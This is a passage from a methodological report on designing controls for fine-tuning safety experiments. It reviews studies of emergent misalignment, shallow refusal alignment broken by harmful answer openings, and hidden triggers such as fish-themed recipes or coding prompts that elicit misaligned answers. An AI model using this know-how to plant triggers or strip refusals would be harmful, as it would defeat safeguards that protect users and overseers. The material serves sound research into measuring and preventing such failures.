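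- The adapter's rank, its scaling and the layers it covers. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained on one harmful dataset with different ranks, and the misalignment score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. Scaling conventions matter as well. EMERGE's settings (rank 32, α = 64) multiply the adapter's output by 11.3 under the rule it uses, α/√r, but by only 2 under the more common α/r.
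- The training seed, although sharing it doesn't remove chance, since one pair of runs is still one draw. The main text of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* states that each control shares its partner's seed, while an appendix states that the adapter seeds differ.
- The starting weights.

Gulati and Raval's study shows how easily a reader could go wrong on the last item, even though it may seem too obvious to list. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which takes images and text, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. A judge then scored answers to unrelated questions about images on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean worse misalignment. The starting model scored 1.37, the model trained on the racist answers scored 70.71, and the model with "benign narrow fine-tuning" scored 40.79.

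Gulati and Raval applied the harmless training to the model they had already trained on the racist answers. They describe this as a test of a repair, and it removed 42% of the misalignment. The effect of harmless training on the starting model is unknown and can't be inferred from the final score of 40.79. It would therefore be wrong to treat that score as a control and conclude that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the score by 39 points and the racist content added another 30.

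The repair result also needs a control. Any further training might have weakened the newly learned behaviour, so testing whether harmless data restores alignment requires a comparison in which the second round of training uses other material, such as the misaligned model's own answers.

Gulati and Raval came close to having a proper control for the harmful data too. They trained models on mixtures that were 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% harmful, with harmless examples as the rest. A mixture with 0% harmful data would have been a benign control with the right starting point. They used the untrained model as the baseline instead, so the jump from 1.37 to 39.12 at 10% combines the effect of the harmful examples with that of fine-tuning. (The paper gives exactly the same score and margin, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the rank-8 model trained only on harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error.)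 Their published examples pair each prompt with both a safe and a harmful answer, so even a prompt-matched control may have been easy to build.

### Training loss and the size of the weight change

Two datasets can match on every item in the list and still change a model's weights by different amounts. Answers to which the model assigns low probability have a high training loss, and they usually produce larger gradients and larger weight changes. It is harder to decide whether a control should match how much the data changes the weights than whether it should match the number of steps.

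Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, encountered the problem while searching for the words in bad medical advice that cause emergent misalignment. They scored all 409,330 answer tokens in a dataset by how much more probable each became in a model already trained on such advice. They then trained new, smaller models on the same text but excluded 40% of the answer tokens from the loss, choosing the highest-scoring 40% in one arm and a random 40% in the control arm. The excluded tokens remained in the context, but the models were not trained to produce them.

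| Share of answers judged misaligned | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens trained | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% left out | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% left out | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random arm shows that training on 40% fewer tokens isn't enough to prevent misalignment, but a large enough cut in the total training signal might still prevent it, whichever tokens carried that signal. The original model tended to give high-scoring tokens a low probability (the correlation was 0.68), so leaving them out removes more than 40% of the loss. If they account for 70% of it, the arm without them trains on the remaining 30%, while the random arm trains on about 60%.

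Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and leave a control that matches the tokens' improbability to future work. They have some evidence against a general failure to learn. The Llama model in the first arm was 3.7 times worse than the one in the random arm at predicting words of confidence and reassurance in unseen bad advice, but only 1.3 times worse on medical vocabulary. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the high-scoring tokens included few medical terms, so the model in the first arm had still trained on most of the medical vocabulary. With one training run per condition, the study provides good evidence that the selected tokens matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of their meaning.

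Matching the loss would have improved that experiment, but it isn't always the right choice. Safety training teaches a model to assign low probability to harmful answers, so high loss is part of what makes harmful data different from harmless data for that model. A harmless answer with equally high loss must be improbable for some other reason, such as strange phrasing or a factual error, and that might affect safety too.

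The size of the weight change raises a related difficulty because it is itself a result of training on the data. Suppose that in the running example the treated model ends at 40% and the control with the same settings ends at 28%, but the control's weights have changed less. Training the control longer, until its weights have changed by the same amount, brings it to 36%. The 12-point and 4-point differences are both correct, but they answer different questions. A firm deciding whether to train on the suspect data at its usual settings should use the 12-point difference. The 4-point difference is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know whether the data does more damage than other data for the same amount of weight change.

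For the content claim as this report defines it, the sensible default is to match the training settings, let the loss and the weight change differ, and report both. An extra run that matches the weight change is worth doing when someone proposes an explanation of how the content reduces safety. A single control can't match everything, because training it for longer to match the weight change means the number of steps no longer matches.

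### Random changes of the same size

One control needs no training data. The experimenter measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights, moves the starting model's weights the same distance in a random direction, and tests whether the resulting model still refuses harmful requests. If it does, distance alone did not cause the fine-tuned model's loss of safety.

The method comes from the work of Peng and colleagues, who used it to map how safety changes around a model and not as a control for a particular dataset. For each layer i, with weights θᵢ and a random direction dᵢ, they computed

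new weights = θᵢ + α × ‖θᵢ‖ × dᵢ ÷ ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a set of weights. Setting α to 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its own size. They tested four open chat models on 80 harmful requests at many values of α. Near the starting model, safety stayed at its original level. Beyond a certain distance it collapsed almost at once, and they named the safe region the "safety basin". To turn this into a control, one would set α separately for each layer, to ‖θ′ᵢ − θᵢ‖ ÷ ‖θᵢ‖, where θ′ᵢ are the treated model's weights.

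A random change is a rather gentle control, partly because it has almost no component along any particular harmful direction. Peng and colleagues cite a formula for the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions, √(2/πn), which is about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. This matters because *AsFT* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B's safety basin is much narrower along harmful directions than along the line between the model's unaligned and aligned versions. If a model stays safe after a random change, that shows that most directions are safe at that distance. Ordinary text might still move the weights in an unsafe direction, so the result doesn't show that only harmful text does.

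The other reason is that a LoRA update has low rank, so it concentrates its effect on a few patterns of activity inside the network, while a random change spreads its effect thinly over all of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the maximum effect on an input from a rank-8 update with eight equally strong components is about 11 times that from a random change of the same overall size. A fairer random control would randomise the directions of the adapter's components but keep their number and strengths.

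The sharp edge of the basin is another reason to match the arms closely on the listed factors. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) contrasts the typically gradual loss of ability under fine-tuning with the loss of safety, which can be sudden. If the treated arm stops just outside the edge and the control arm just inside it, a few dozen extra training steps could produce most of the difference between them.

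## Format-only controls

When researchers train a control on harmless answers to the same prompts, those answers may still differ in form from the suspect ones. For example, the suspect answers might be numbered lists that begin "Sure, here are the steps", while the harmless answers are short paragraphs. The difference between the two models then reflects the lists and the opening as well as the harmful content. A format-only control deals with this by keeping the form of the suspect data and replacing its content with something neutral.

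Format covers several features of the training examples:

- the layout, such as a list, a block of code or running text
- the length of the answers
- the opening words
- the register, meaning how formal, friendly or confident the answers sound
- the chat template, including any system prompt

Researchers can change the format and keep the content by rewriting each answer, for example turning a list of steps into a paragraph, and then checking that they added and removed nothing of substance. They can change the content and keep the format by replacing a numbered list on how to hot-wire a car with one on how to change a tyre, written at the same length and in the same cheerful tone. The prompt then has to change too, because tyre-changing instructions don't answer a question about stealing cars. The chat template is the easiest feature to vary, since software adds it automatically and the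 wording of the answers doesn't change.

### The two-by-two design

Combining each kind of content with each kind of format gives four fine-tuned models. In the running example, the rate is 40% for the treated model and 28% for the control. Suppose the control's answers were also plainer in form, and the other two models have the remaining rates in this table.

| | Suspect format | Plain format |
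|---|---|---|
| Suspect content | 40% | 31% |
| Neutral content | 34% | 28% |

The neutral, plain arm shows what this kind of training does anyway. The format-only control, at 34%, shows how much the format adds without the suspect content, which is 6 points. The arm with suspect content in a plain format shows how much the content adds without its format, which is 3 points. That leaves 3 of the 12 points, which appear only when content and format occur together. Statisticians call this an interaction:

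interaction = (40 − 34) − (31 − 28) = 3

So the content effect is 6 points in the suspect format and 3 points in the plain one. With only the 40% and 28% arms, the estimate would have been 12 points.

Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the errors of all four arms. If each rate has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error is 2.8 points for the difference between two arms and 4 points for the interaction, so an interaction of 3 points would be too small to distinguish from noise.

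### Harmless content in different styles

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, came close to running the control in the bottom row of this table. They took harmless instructions from Alpaca, cut each one down to its core request, asked for the answer in one of six styles, such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to", and had GPT-4o write the answers. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples per style and tested them on 2,134 harmful requests that asked for the same style. The table gives the percentage-point change in each model's harmful-answer rate on that style from before to after fine-tuning.

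| Style in training and testing | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

These are total changes, so they include any effect that fine-tuning has regardless of style. The differences between styles are better evidence that format matters, but they don't fully isolate its effect. Before training, some of the models already answered many harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English, so their rates had less room to rise.

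A smaller experiment on the Llama model separated style from fine-tuning more clearly. Xiao and colleagues trained copies of the model on 1,000 harmless examples each, with a different style for each copy, and tested every copy in six styles. Every style of training raised the harmful-answer rate. Lists raised it most overall, which agrees with a 2024 finding by He and colleagues. The rise was sharpest when the training and test styles matched. Replacing some of the styled examples with unstyled versions of the same requests removed much of the increase.

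After training on "Create a list to", the model also became less safe on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, so it had learned more than the fixed phrase. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared only the word "Create".

The content in these arms was neutral but differed between styles, because GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each one. A legal document on the role of analytics in marketing will make different points from a poem on the same topic. Still, all of the content was harmless, so harmful content can't explain why one style did more damage than another.

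### The same content in another format

Research on emergent misalignment has tested the top row, where the content is suspect in both arms. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice produce more misalignment than insecure code, and asked whether the advice format was responsible. They rewrote three datasets:

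- Bad medical advice became code. A question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation turned into a request for a function with fields for the routine and any supplements.
- Unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became functions that return the preference as text.
- Insecure code became advice about programming.

They then asked the fine-tuned models the usual open-ended questions and counted answers that were both misaligned and coherent. The rate fell for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. This is a relative fall, so a rate of 20% would drop to 9.5%.

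It isn't entirely clear what the fall means. Li and colleagues conclude that the advice format produces more misalignment than the code format. But they also describe drops from changing the format "from advice-seeking to coding, and vice versa". If insecure code became less harmful when they rewrote it as advice, then the code format can't be protecting the model, and the rewriting itself may weaken the data. A useful control would use the same tool to rewrite bad medical advice as different bad medical advice, without changing the format.

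The rewriting also changed some of the content. In the published example of insecure code turned into advice, the assistant says that the flaw is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". The original code contains the flaw but doesn't include this reassurance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that incorrect advice in several fields misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, but attributed the difference to how the advice data was generated. Li and colleagues tested format better, because they started from the same examples in both arms. However, their rewriting was also a new way of generating data, so their test doesn't rule out the generation method as the explanation.

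The best evidence for the bottom row comes from the matched benign controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where good answers to the same prompts produced almost no misalignment. Together, the two studies suggest that format has little effect here by itself but interacts with harmful content, affecting how far it spreads. This is tentative because the studies used different models and training settings.

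### Format at test time

Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance as the distance between the starting model's internal activations on the test prompts and on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They calculated this after averaging scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts less about any single prompt. Rewriting advice as code may therefore have stopped ordinary questions from triggering the misbehaviour without removing it.

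The format of the test can change the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites Dickson (2025) as finding that reported rates of emergent misalignment are highly sensitive to the response format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked eight ordinary questions both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, as in the code data.

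With no system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when the training data was 90% insecure code. With the coding prompt, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time. The rate under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, so the request for a Python string can't be the only cause. (An unusual format can also mislead the judge, which may misread a one-letter answer, for example.)

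The trigger can also be subject matter instead of format. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that all had the same general form but contained poison only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time and never to the same remark about a road trip.

Each arm of a two-by-two study therefore needs testing in both formats, which means eight rates instead of four. Li and colleagues measured their 52.5% fall with ordinary questions. Asking the models trained on code-format data to answer in code would show how much of the misalignment had actually gone.

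*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the chat template alone can affect safety. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems and varied the template in training and in testing. The table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests for which a GPT-4 judge gave the model's response the most harmful score, averaged over three training seeds.

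| Training template | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain chat | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

The mathematics problems are the same in every row. For each test template, training with that same template did the most damage. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly followed the pattern, but when it was tested with the plain template, training on that template did the least damage (22.75%, against 30.50% and 36.25% for the other two).

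If a study trained and tested its treated model with the Alpaca template and its control with plain chat, the template alone could produce a 35-point difference, even with identical training examples.

### How answers begin

One explanation for such large format effects is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

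"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" showed that the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest of it. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. Starting the safety-trained model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate to 42.1%.

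To locate the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions at each position t in a harmful answer:

D(t) = KL( p_safe(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. D(t) was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the early tokens most, and six training steps raised the harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

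If this account is right, any data that changes how answers begin could weaken refusals, including harmless data. Qi and colleagues tested it by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the opening. Their method multiplies each token's gradient by a weight

w(t) = 2σ(βₜ × [log p_start(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)])

where σ is the logistic function, p_start is the starting model's probability for the token and p is the current one. The weight begins at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was at the start. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth.

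With this limit, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples raised its harmful-answer rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned the task almost as well. So in this model, much of the safety loss from harmless data seems to depend on changes to the opening.

Xiao and colleagues later applied the same limit to their six styles. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-answer rate rose by no more than 0.6 points for any style. But when Gemma-3-12B was trained on Shakespearean English, its rate rose by 26.7 points with the limit and 16.0 without it, so protecting the opening isn't always enough.

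Later work has mostly tried to explain why safety training is shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and a training signal that decays over the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for two common training methods. But safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request before deciding, in which the effect of safety training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models but does not establish that this kind of training affects only style.

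A format-only control should therefore match the opening words especially closely. If the suspect answers begin "Sure, here is", the neutral ones should too. Researchers could also train another copy of the model on the suspect data but leave the first five answer tokens out of the loss, much as Masud and Parvez left out selected words.

### A graded ladder

A two-by-two design treats format as a single factor. A series of controls, each adding one more feature of the real data, can show which features of the format matter. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, built such a series for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The study measured task success rather than safety, but its design would transfer well to safety studies.

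Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete household tasks in a text-based game. In some arms, the model also learned to predict what it would see next, using a fixed schema for its location, the objects in view and the state of containers. Wang wanted to find out whether correct predictions improved the model's play.

| Training arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.5% |
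| Extra passes over the same data | 48.9% |
| Random words to predict | 61.5% |
| Random strings in the correct schema | 73.4% |
| Real predictions matched to the wrong situations | 76.0% |
| True predictions | 69.3% |

If we compared only the first and last rows, we would attribute a gain of about 20 points to the true predictions. The rows between them suggest that extra computation didn't help, that learning to produce almost any text did, and that correct content added nothing beyond that.

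The table shows only one training seed per arm, so the difference between random words and the correct schema is less certain than it looks. Over three seeds, the mismatched predictions scored 76.0%, 60.4% and 48.9%. Their average, 61.8%, is almost the same as the score from the single run on random words. Random strings in the schema averaged 70.6%, so the schema may still help, but one run on random words is too little to tell.

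Wang found a different pattern in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the true predictions at full strength reduced success to zero in two of three seeds, while performance did not collapse in the single run on mismatched predictions or the single run on the prompt format alone. Content may increase risk even when it doesn't improve task performance, so a safety study can't base its conclusion on a series of controls that measured task performance.

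A safety version could start with an arm trained on the model's own answers, which add training steps but little new text. The next arms would use random words, then neutral answers in the layout of the suspect data, then neutral answers that also copy its opening and register, and finally the suspect data itself. Shuffling the suspect answers among the prompts would not make a neutral arm, because the harmful text would still be there. The random-word arm would need a test of general ability, since a model that has learned to write nonsense may look safe.

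### Whether format and content can be separated

A critic can reasonably object that no control could match the form of a harmful answer without also teaching the model to comply, because the form of an answer is part of the behaviour being tested. "I cannot help with that" is a short, polite answer with a standard opening, and it is also the safe behaviour that the test measures. Similarly, "Sure, here is how" is an opening phrase that also agrees to the request.

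The experiments on opening tokens don't answer this objection. Qi and colleagues showed that safety loss depends on changes at the start of the answer, but the start is also where the model commits to helping or refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to think that safety doesn't depend only on the opening. Models started refusing again when the marker that normally begins an assistant's answer was inserted into the middle of a harmful one, so they could evidently still detect the harm after the opening had failed to produce a refusal.

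This problem, like the one with matched benign controls, mainly affects attack datasets made of harmful requests. Bad medical advice, by contrast, can have the same length, tone and opening as good advice.

When format and content can't be fully separated, the two-by-two design can still bound the content effect. In the example, suppose the suspect format differs from the plain one only in its eager opening and its list layout. If the opening counts as format, the content effect in the suspect format is 40 − 34 = 6 points. If it counts as content, the right control would have the lists but not the opening. If neither feature makes the model safer, that control would end between 28% and 34%, so the content effect would be between 6 and 12 points.

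The proviso matters because the lists and the opening could have opposite effects. If the lists lowered the harmful-answer rate by 3 points and the opening raised it by 9, the format-only control would still end at 34%, but a control with lists and no eager opening would end at 25%. The content effect, with the opening included, would then be 15 points. Training this extra control would separate the effect of the lists from that of the opening, so no one would have to decide whether "Sure, here is how" is format or content.

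## Learning-rate sweeps and the amount of training

Even when two arms share every setting, comparing them at a single learning rate can mislead, because the result shows the effect of the data only at that rate. Drug developers test several doses because a trial at 5 mg doesn't show what 50 mg would do. Fine-tuning studies likewise need to train each arm at several learning rates and plot safety loss against learning rate.

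### One learning rate gives one point on a curve

Suppose the 40% and 28% in the running example came from training at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the researchers repeat both arms at four other learning rates. The starting model's result is still 5%.

| Learning rate | Treated model | Control arm | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| 0.00001 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
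| 0.00002 | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| 0.00005 | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

The gap between the two arms in the table is small at low learning rates because neither model has changed much, and small at high ones because neither has much room left to get worse. A team that tested only 0.000005 would conclude that the suspect data is safe, while a team that tested only 0.0001 would conclude that training itself does nearly all the damage and the content of the data hardly matters.

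The curves can also be compared by the learning rate at which each reaches the same percentage. The treated model reaches 28% at a learning rate of about 0.0000145 (interpolating on a logarithmic scale), while the control reaches it at 0.00002, about 1.4 times as high. Pharmacologists call this kind of ratio relative potency. Floors and ceilings affect it less than they affect a difference in percentage points, so it is worth reporting as well.

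The amount of training depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. Adam and its variants, the usual optimizers for this work, change each weight by an amount on the order of the learning rate at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a crude measure of the total. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a defence that constrains internal features linked to misalignment, follows this logic. Its one-epoch runs start at 0.000075 and decay steadily to zero, averaging 0.0000375. Its longer runs use a constant 0.0000375 to keep the first epoch roughly comparable. The defence worked for one epoch, but misalignment came back as training continued, so a result from one amount of training may not hold for a larger amount.

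The same learning rate can also affect some models more than others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them with identical settings. At any fixed learning rate, the models with more pre-training lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. The experiment tested general ability rather than safety, but it suggests that when two models fine-tuned at the same learning rate lose different amounts of safety, the gap may not reflect how robust their safety training is.

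It is still common to report results for only one combination of learning rate and training length. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports its main comparison at a learning rate of 0.0001 after 300 steps, and extends selected runs to 1,000 steps to see whether the safety loss persists. The longer runs are a useful check, but they vary only the number of steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) complain that many claims about which narrow datasets cause the most misalignment overlook simple settings such as the learning rate.

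### How to run a sweep

The basic rule is to train every arm on the same grid of learning rates. The grid should run from a rate at which the model barely learns the task to one at which its general ability starts to decline, with each rate two or three times the previous one. Five rates, two arms and three seeds make 30 runs, which take a lot of compute for a very large model but fairly little for the models with 1 to 8 billion weights that most of these studies use.

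Each run should also save several checkpoints, with more of them early on, because safety can change within the first few steps. However, a checkpoint from a long run differs somewhat from the final model of a shorter one. If the learning rate decays to zero over 1,000 steps, the model at step 300 has trained almost entirely at high rates, whereas in a run planned for 300 steps the rate would have reached zero by then. The arms therefore need the same schedule as well as the same step count.

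Researchers should measure task performance as well as the harmful-answer rate at every point in a sweep. Without it, they can't tell a setting that preserves safety from one that teaches the model nothing. This is one reason *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues for choosing settings based on a capability goal. The arms often learn different tasks (writing insecure code in one, secure code in the other), so they also need a shared test of general ability.

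Recording training loss as well takes little extra work. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell. They then trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which rose and fell repeatedly, and looked for a run that had learned the data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With more than 200 questions, it shrank to between about 2 and 5 points. For this model and dataset, how much the model learned affected alignment far more than the shape of the schedule did. Other sweeps can mislead in the same way, because the largest difference among many noisy comparisons will look impressive even if there is no real effect.

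For that reason, researchers should choose how to compare the curves before they see them. One reasonable summary is the average content effect over the grid, which is 6 points in the example. Reporting only the 12 points at 0.00002 would pick out the most favourable row.

### Better settings on the same data

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) challenged the belief that harmless fine-tuning inevitably damages safety by varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients are combined before each update. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs so that the model would not stay safe simply because it had learned less.

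The table shows the main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful-answer rate is the share of 520 harmful requests that the model did not refuse, according to a keyword rule. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Harmful-answer rate, default settings | Harmful-answer rate, best settings | MT-Bench, default | MT-Bench, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 4.46 | 4.89 |
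| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 4.98 | 4.67 |
| Identity-shift attack | 45.77% | 0% | 3.03 | 3.03 |

On Dolly, better settings removed most of the harmful answers and kept the model's ordinary answers at least as good. The model could therefore have learned from Dolly without most of the damage seen at the default settings. Kim and colleagues also found that the harmful-answer rate rose with the distance the weights had moved, which fits the safety basin described earlier.

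The keyword rule probably overstates the improvement. It counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" but also "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". An answer that says "Hello!" and then explains how to pick a lock would pass. When GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), the average on Dolly fell from 1.594 to 1.338. Measured from the minimum of 1, that is a 43% drop, compared with 71% under the keyword rule.

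The 4.62% also depends on the test. The best settings reduced the harmful-answer rate only from 57.50% to 48.85% on requests disguised with jailbreak techniques. On harmless prompts that resemble such requests, the tuned model's score fell from 80.48 to 74.76, so some of the gain may have come from refusing more. Two other models lost more safety even at their best settings. On the 520 direct requests, the harmful-answer rate was 13.27% for a Qwen model and 18.27% for a Phi model.

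Kim and colleagues blame poor optimization, but one of their own results shows that the data matters too. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the 520 requests after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and only one (0.19%) after training on 50,000. If these runs used the default settings, as they appear to have, then the same amount of training led the model to answer 15.96% of requests with Dolly and none with ORCA. ORCA was the dataset most similar to safety training data, but Kim and colleagues considered its similarity score of 0.013 too low to explain the result. They give no GPT-4o grades for ORCA, so it's also possible that ORCA taught the model phrases that satisfy the keyword rule.

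The experiments therefore refute the claim that fine-tuning damages safety no matter how it is done. We can't tell from them which feature of Dolly made it riskier than ORCA, because the two datasets differ in prompts, length, style and authorship.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) applied dose-response reasoning to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code. Each run was one epoch over 5,400 examples, or 43 steps, and most models had two seeds. The models then completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment.

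Their measure is the gap in alignment between the insecure-code model and the secure-code model, and a positive gap means that the insecure-code model is less aligned. The gap reflects the effect of the training data's content, not the total change from fine-tuning.

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
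| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models had a significant gap on both seeds, hence the finding that emergent misalignment is consistent in 2 of 12 models. Of the other seven models, six showed no effect and one lacked usable data for its second seed.

Models that started out better aligned fell further after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), probably because they were more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Initial alignment hardly predicted the gap between the insecure-code models and the secure-code controls (−0.15).

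The finding that 2 of 12 models qualified comes from testing each model at only one training dose. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate by a rule of thumb and did not sweep it for the open models, so some of the other ten might have qualified at a higher rate. The same problem affects their correlation of 0.67 between model size and the gap, since the learning rates may also have varied with size. The count also depends on noise. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base did not qualify, although its gap of 1.34 on the first seed was larger than either gap for Qwen3-235B, which did.

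For their main result, they took the latest checkpoint without a significant gap from each of the seven runs that ended with one, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had already learned. The average was 93%, and five of the seven runs had reached at least 90%. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run shows most clearly that the task and the misalignment have different dose-response curves. Its gap stayed near zero until step 8, by which time the model had learned 93.3% of the task, and then rose sharply.

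The other cases are less clear, because a checkpoint counts as safe whenever the difference has a p-value of 0.05 or more. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the gap of 2.29 points on the second seed had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. If the model's checkpoints were equally noisy, one with a gap of 1.7 points would have counted as safe. Searching for the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints where chance made the gap look small.

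OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o's gap on this benchmark as 13.4 percentage points, or 1.34 on the ten-point scale, which would make the reduction 58%.) They tried only one reduced rate, so it is unknown whether 0.3 times the default would have done as well or 0.01 times would have removed the rest of the gap.

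By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. The latest safe checkpoint came on average after 38.6% of the learning, and no model reached 90% before becoming misaligned, so early stopping couldn't prevent the harm without losing a larger share of the learning. Truthfulness was easier to protect. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and in four of the six cases with a safe checkpoint, that checkpoint came after at least 90% of the learning.

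The 93% and the 38.6% are not directly comparable, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by coding behaviour for the first and by training loss for the second. Loss often keeps falling after a model has picked up the behaviour, because the model is still learning the details of particular answers. A model at 38.6% of its loss reduction may therefore already give reckless advice most of the time. The test also includes questions on human safety and welfare, so part of the measured harm may be the reckless advice the model was trained to give.

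### A ranking that held across learning rates

If content matters, its effect should survive a change of dose, at least in direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, provide a good test. They wanted to predict which harmless examples do the most damage to safety, and developed a score called SQSD. It begins with two directions in the space of weights. The danger direction runs from the starting model to a copy trained on unsafe answers, and the safety direction runs to a copy with extra safety training. For a training example z,

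score(z) = Σₘ [cos(ΔWₘ, danger) − cos(ΔWₘ, safety)]

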